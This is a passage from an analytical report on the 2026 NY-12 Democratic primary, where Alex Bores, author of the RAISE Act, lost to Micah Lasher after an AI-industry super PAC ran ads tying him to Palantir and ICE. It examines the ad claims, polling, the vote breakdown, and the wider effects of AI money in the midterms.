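Within days of the advertisement's release, over the last weekend of January, lawyers for Bores's campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and to the stations running the spot, alleging "false and defamatory statements", as reported in City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*. The campaign had reason to write to the stations because American broadcasters can refuse a super PAC's advertisements and can be sued over their content, whereas they must run a federal candidate's own advertisements uncensored. The campaign complained that Think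 Big had bought the airtime too late on Friday for stations to pull the spot before Monday.

City & State could not find out whether any station planned to take the ad down. Think Big continued the same attack, and Klein was still playing his listeners a clip of the same claims in April.

Vlasto replied by accusing Bores of hypocrisy and demanding that he disclose everything about his time at Palantir, including his products, clients and pay, and whether ICE had used anything he worked on. The demand was odd because Think Big had already told voters in the advertisement that Bores built technology for ICE and roughly how much he earned from it. If Think Big had evidence of that, it did not need Bores to supply it. Vlasto also used milder wording than the advertisement, saying that Bores had spent years "working inside the very systems he attacks", which is much easier to defend than saying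 that he powered deportations.

### Palantir's employees and its co-founder

Two current and three former Palantir employees said the campaign against Bores was opportunistic, according to Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*. Some thought the advertisements misrepresented his record, and others said Palantir's approach to its ICE work had changed since he left. Developments Today's *The Campaign Against a Former Employee*, a summary of the same reporting, adds that employees were using a Slack channel to share the campaign material they received. Five people are a small sample, and former colleagues may simply like him. Their comments also provide little evidence of which contracts he worked on.

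The employees were also annoyed that Lonsdale, Palantir's co-founder, was backing Leading the Future. The advertisement did not mention his support. When City & State asked about it, Vlasto said that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican affiliate, not to Think Big. The filings support his account, listing Lonsdale's company as the only donor to American Mission apart from Leading the Future itself.

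The defence is still weak, because both affiliates belong to one network. If the network thinks a few years on Palantir's staff should keep someone out of Congress, it should be reluctant to take money from one of the company's founders. But this objection concerns only the network's sincerity. If Bores really had built deportation software, voters would have had good reason to care, regardless of who paid for the advertisements.

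Bores and his sympathisers in turn overstated the connection between Palantir and the super PAC. Bores told Fast Company that Palantir's co-founder, Lonsdale, "started a Super PAC" that was lying about him, but Lonsdale was one of several backers. Klein listed Lonsdale among the group's largest donors, but the gift from Lonsdale's company in the early filings was about a third of one percent of what the lead committee raised. CNN corrected its story to make clear that Palantir's current executives were not among Leading the Future's donors.

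### Donations and "bought and sold"

At the start of February, Leading the Future released another Palantir spot on social media, this time saying, accurately, that the company's employees were donating to Bores. Bores had said in October that they gave $15,200 of the $1.2 million he raised on his first day, a little over 1%. Transformer's *Palantir* lists 24 contributions to him worth $32,650, about 90% of the money it records Palantir employees giving to federal candidates. The larger donors were mostly engineers and software developers.

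The donations don't clearly count against him. They could mean that he is still close to the company, or that staff who share his objections to its leadership want him in Congress. They are also too small a part of his fundraising to suggest that he depended on Palantir. Saltonstall (2026) noted in *Meet the UES Candidate Running to Represent Both the UES and UWS* that mailers continued the theme and that one line of attack called him an "expert in hypocrisy".

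By June, Think Big's advertisements had shifted to Bores's outside support. *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate on 4 June were about Bores, and that in the first of them Think Big claimed corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. His rivals made a similar case on stage. Lasher said Bores was telling "half the story" by leaving out Anthropic, which Lasher said was spending $1 million to elect him, and a crypto billionaire who was spending $3.5 million. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, called Bores's proposed AI rules "a dream come true" for tech companies.

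Leading the Future told The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had spent $21 million supporting Bores through five super PACs, somewhat more than reporters counted. The crypto billionaire was Larsen, who is also an investor in Anthropic, and the $3.5 million figure was accurate. Lasher's $1 million may have been a personal gift from Amodei.

Saying Bores was "bought" is a different claim, because it means that the money changed what he did. Like the donations from AI safety circles, this money came after the bill had passed, so the groups more likely backed him because they already agreed with him. Lasher's version, that Bores would be beholden to his backers once in office, is more reasonable, but it is a prediction and applies to any candidate with large outside support, including Lasher, who had Bloomberg's.

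### Who checked the claims

No fact-checking organisation appears to have rated any of these advertisements. The nearest comparison is an attack on the Massachusetts congressman Seth Moulton, also in a Democratic primary, for voting for a resolution that included one sentence thanking ICE. PolitiFact rated that attack "Mostly False" because it contained some truth but gave a misleading impression of his record. The Palantir advertisement is similar in structure but has more factual basis, since Bores spent more than four years at the company.

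Local and trade reporters, chiefly at City & State and Fast Company, were left to check the advertisements' claims. City & State was the most useful because it tested both sides, reporting that Bores denied working on the ICE contract and that he had been slow to leave Palantir. Klein was less balanced. He told listeners that Bores had worked for Palantir and that the rest of the attack was "not what you might call true", which leaves out ICE's documented use of Palantir's software.

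Sympathetic outlets sometimes stated Bores's account as fact or embellished it. In The American Prospect, Wimbish wrote without attribution that Bores quit over Palantir's immigration work, and quoted a supporter who said that his "next move was to go into civil service". Bores actually went to Merlon.ai next and did not run for office for almost three years. Legal AF (2026) repeated the mistake after the campaign, on 4 December 2026, when *Palantir INSIDER Turns Against Big Tech as AI Industry SPENDS BIG* introduced him as having left Palantir "in order to pursue public office and regulate the AI industry".

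## The vote and its effect on AI safety politics

Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes, with 41,940 (38.9%) to Bores's 37,637 (34.9%) out of 107,890 in the certified count. Jack Schlossberg was third with 11,719, followed by Nina Schwalbe, a public health specialist, with 7,819 and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican activist, with 6,588. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, about 2% of everyone who voted, had picked him instead. Think Big's $8.16 million could have swayed that many voters, as could several other factors.

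### Where the votes came from

Lasher won because of his lead on the West Side. He led by 6,293 votes in Assembly Districts 67 and 69, which include the Upper West Side, while Bores led by 1,990 in the rest of NY-12. Lasher represents the 69th district in the Assembly, and Linda Rosenthal, who represents the 67th, endorsed him. The area is also Nadler's base. In 2022, its voters helped Nadler beat Carolyn Maloney, a long-serving East Side congresswoman, after redistricting forced them to run against each other. This time, Nadler endorsed Lasher and Maloney endorsed Bores.

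This map can't show the effect of the advertising because Think Big campaigned across the district, leaving no area without the attacks for comparison. A local base explains why Lasher did so well in the west, but Bores also did worse than expected in the east, where his own Assembly seat is, losing many Upper East Side precincts to Lasher that observers had expected Bores to carry.

Bores may have lost those precincts because of the attacks. Age may also have been a factor, since he did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. A few weeks before the primary, a Siena poll for AARP, the lobby group for older Americans, put Lasher ahead by 32% to 21% among likely voters aged 50 and over.

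### Whether the attacks hurt Bores or helped him

NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks the attacks backfired. He said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved, and that the backlash lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores had already said in March that the ads were helping his name recognition, according to West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress*.

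Calvin's claim about the early polls is hard to confirm, because no poll from before the group's November announcement seems to be public. The one poll with Bores in single digits dates from February, after Think Big had run two advertisements, and it came from Schoen Cooperman, a firm that polled for Leading the Future.

Many of the other polls also had clients with a stake in the results. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported two polls taken within days of each other, one from Leading the Future that put Bores at 11% and one from Public First that put him at 20%. City & State's *Poll* (2026) reported that Conway's campaign paid for the first GQR poll. The poll in Honan's *Polling Results* (2026) was mostly about rebuilding Penn Station and was conducted for a group that wanted a new station. A television station sponsored Emerson College Polling's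 *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* (2026). Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) is useful because Hart polled again in May.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman | 4–9 February | 9% | 8% | 23% |
| Schoen Cooperman | 22–25 February | 11% | 6% | 23% |
| GQR | 25 February–2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| Public Policy Polling | 26–27 February | 20% | 19% | 18% |
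| Hart | 9–13 March | 19% | 14% | 22% |
| Honan | 16–22 April | 19% | 28% | 20% |
| Hart | 6–9 May | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| Tavern Research | 11–15 May | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| GQR | 12–14 May | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| Emerson | 16–17 May | 20% | 22% | 11% |

Pollsters' results varied so much that only polls from the same firm can safely be compared. Bores rose from 11% to 26% in GQR's polls, but this is weak evidence for the backfire theory because Lasher, whom the super PAC did not target, rose from 11% to 23%. In Hart's polls, Bores gained two points and Lasher gained six. Schlossberg's support fell as theirs rose.

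Bores's position relative to Lasher, his main rival, barely changed over several months of attacks. Polls had him level with Lasher or up to five points ahead in February, and between four points ahead and two behind in May.

An Emerson poll in mid-May, five weeks before the vote, had Lasher two points ahead with 32% undecided, and he won by four. Think Big did most of its spending in the last eight weeks, so its advertisements may have pushed some late deciders towards Lasher. But a two-point shift is well within the poll's margin of error of 4.8 points, and Public First was spending heavily to push voters the other way.

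The polls on what people thought of Bores are also easy to misread. In March, Hart Research Associates found that 20% of likely voters had recently heard mostly negative things about him and 14% mostly positive things, while 53% had heard nothing. He was still more liked than disliked, by 37% to 17%. Among voters who knew all four leading candidates he led Lasher by 38% to 24%. (That group was smaller, and people who follow a primary closely in March are unusual.)

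In late April, a Honan poll put Bores at 42% favourable and 42% unfavourable. Much of the apparent damage from the attacks must come from differences between the Honan and Hart polls. Lasher, whom Think Big had not attacked, had a 38% unfavourable rating in Honan's poll but only 6% in Hart's.

The attacks did give Bores something to campaign on. On the day Leading the Future named him as its target, he said of its message, "I just basically forward that to my constituents." He had raised more than $2.2 million by the end of 2025, against about $1.4 million for Lasher. But he was already good at raising money before the group named him, having raised $1.2 million of that total on his first day as a candidate.

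Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who has worked for Google and Facebook, said in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* that being a target had "elevated [Bores] above the field", but that it would be a net negative if the group then spent $2 million on advertisements and he lost. The announcement may have helped make Bores a front-runner, and the advertisements may then have cost him votes.

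### Lasher's backers and Bores's own

Lasher had worked for Nadler, Bloomberg and Hochul, and all three endorsed him. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026) quotes Nadler thanking voters for choosing "a worthy successor". Bloomberg's $10 million was also more than Think Big spent. An inherited base, a popular predecessor's endorsement and a large advertising budget could easily account for four points.

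Prediction markets support this explanation. They had Lasher well ahead in early March, when most polls showed him tied with Bores or trailing and the Leading the Future network had spent only $1.95 million against Bores. Traders were presumably counting on Lasher's endorsements and base, though they also knew the super PAC had promised to spend millions more.

Establishment support did not guarantee a win that night. In two other Manhattan districts, the sitting congressmen Dan Goldman and Adriano Espaillat lost their primaries despite the backing of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House. Hochul had also endorsed Goldman. Both men lost to challengers endorsed by Mayor Zohran Mamdani, but Mamdani stayed out of the NY-12 race, so Lasher did not face an opponent with his endorsement.

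The money spent on Bores's behalf may also have hurt him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) described how he became known as an underdog opposing heavy tech spending, and how another part of Silicon Valley then stepped in to support him. Having some tech billionaires pay for his advertisements made it harder for him to campaign against tech billionaires, as his rivals pointed out in the debates. But there is little direct evidence that voters punished him for it. The pro-Bores super PACs had spent only about $600,000 by early March and more than $10 million by mid-June, and his share of the vote rose over that period. Their advertisements may also have won him more votes than the embarrassment lost him.

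Lasher's base and endorsements are the best supported of the four explanations, because they match the map and the early forecasts. The attacks could still have decided a race this close. Testing that would take something like an experiment in which some voters did not see the advertisements, and nobody appears to have run one.

### A winner who backed the same bill

Think Big's advertisements, whatever their effect on Bores, did not get Leading the Future a congressman who shared its views. Lasher, who beat Bores, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In an interview with The New Yorker, Bores could not name a policy on which they disagreed. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Rogelberg reported that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. Lasher won the seat in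 November and will probably vote on AI much as Bores would have.

Bores's defeat still helped Leading the Future. Having written an AI law and campaigned on the subject, he would have put more effort into it in Congress than a member who merely agreed with him. The result was a clearer loss for Public First. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First's backers wanted to be able to say they had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

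Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's loss. When Axios asked about it, Vlasto said the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the restraint as a sign that "they know they were not responsible for it". One muted statement is weak evidence for that, because boasting about having bought a result would have been bad publicity for an already unpopular industry, even if the group privately thought its spending had worked.

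### The theory that other politicians were the target

Many of Bores's allies think beating him was never the main purpose. Adam Billen, Calvin's colleague at Encode AI, argued that Leading the Future wanted "to scare other legislators into submission". In his view, the group used its advertisement about the RAISE Act to show politicians what would get them into trouble, and the one about ICE to show how bad the trouble would be. Kovacevich, who is much less hostile to the industry, also thinks both networks were partly signalling to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning that it would target anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First was promising to defend them.

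Bores went further in his article for The Nation, writing that the super PAC's founders "said publicly that they want to 'make an example' of me". There seems to be no public statement in which a founder says this, so the phrase should probably be credited to Bores. In his concession speech, he said more carefully that some of the most powerful people on the planet had "decided they wanted to make me an example". He may well be right about their motives, but that is different from saying they admitted it.

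On the record, Vlasto described a different aim, saying the first advertisement was meant to present Bores as an "outlier" from a bipartisan coalition that saw AI's promise. The same day, the group released an advertisement supporting Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, and spent more than $700,000 on it. Vlasto said he wanted to provide a "contrast" with Bores.

The deterrence theory explains the group's behaviour better than Vlasto's account does. A super PAC that only wanted Bores to lose had no need to announce, seven months before the vote, that it would spend millions against him because of a particular bill. Publicly rewarding one candidate while punishing another is also a good way to influence how other politicians behave.

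The campaign did alarm some legislators. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House of Representatives, belongs to a group of about 20 state legislators who work on technology and keep in touch with one another. "It's terrifying," she said early in 2026. "We're all pretty nervous." But she was running for the state Senate at the time, and she said the attacks had also made members of the group want to help each other.

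What happened next gives little support to the idea that the campaign silenced people:

- New York legislators introduced their 180-odd AI bills while Think Big was attacking Bores.
- Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his state Senate contest on the same day that Bores lost. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had campaigned against AI super PAC money.
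- Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the US Senate in Michigan, published a plan days later that went much further than the RAISE Act, with public ownership of AI companies and an agency to evaluate models before release. When The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* asked about retaliation, he replied, "What's another hundred-million-dollar super PAC, I guess?"
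- Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the state's AI audit law, in July, although Illinois was one of Leading the Future's first target states.

None of these is a perfect test. Fiefia stood up to the White House, but there is no sign that anyone spent $8 million on advertisements against him. Illinois's legislature normally finishes its regular session by the end of May, so its members probably voted before they knew that Bores had lost. The bigger difficulty is that successful deterrence is nearly invisible, because legislators who decide not to write a bill don't usually announce it. Bores claimed in The Nation that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. If they did, that would be the sort of effect to worry about.

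### The general election

The two AI networks put $50.7 million into the primaries and then became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He suggested that the main story of AI money in the midterms might turn out to be NY-12, a race that "forced the industry to step away from the limelight". The campaign finance experts he interviewed attributed the caution to the public's growing anger about data centres and jobs, which would have given the super PACs a reason to retreat even if Bores had never run.

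*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, but that $4.8 million went to supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either AI super PAC network backed in close races also lost, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night.

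Many of these candidates would have lost with any backer because Republicans did badly in general in November, so the super PACs' results are not as bad as they look. Spending on safe seats is also less of a retreat than it appears, because a donation that cannot change who gets elected can still buy goodwill with someone who will vote on AI bills for years.

Even so, the industry did not seem pleased with the results of its spending. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank, enough to campaign against another candidate in 2028 as a warning to others.

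### How much voters cared about AI

On a more sceptical reading, most voters were thinking about other issues. Blue Rose Research, the polling firm of the Democratic strategist David Shor, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI ranked 29th in importance. It had risen more than any other issue, but from a very low starting point. In NY-12, the AARP poll found that older voters were concerned mainly with Social Security and affordability.

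This is compatible with polls in which large majorities say they want AI regulated. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People can sincerely believe this and still choose a congressman for other reasons. Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, compared AI to gun control, where Congress rarely acts even though close to 90% of people in both parties support background checks.

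Low interest in AI would have limited both sides in Manhattan. It would help explain why Bores could not win on the issue and why Think Big moved so quickly from the RAISE Act to ICE. It also makes the primary a poor measure of voters' views on AI safety, as does the fact that voters who cared about the RAISE Act could choose between its author and a co-sponsor.

### What Bores has done since

On 15 September 2026, Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. It had already raised $10 million, nearly three times what his campaign had raised by early June, and it aims to raise another $20 million in 2027. Bores does not intend to match Leading the Future's advertising, though he told Gioino that he wished he had the resources to do so. Who Decides plans to work in 11 battleground states through organisations already active there, and to persuade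 groups trusted by Democrats to agree on "a shared floor of an agenda" for AI.

Bores also said that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since his election, and that 16 members of Congress had done so in the previous week, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew attention in Washington. He did not name them, and all of them were Democrats. But if his count is right, a good number of ambitious politicians were not afraid to be associated with him, even though Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat him.
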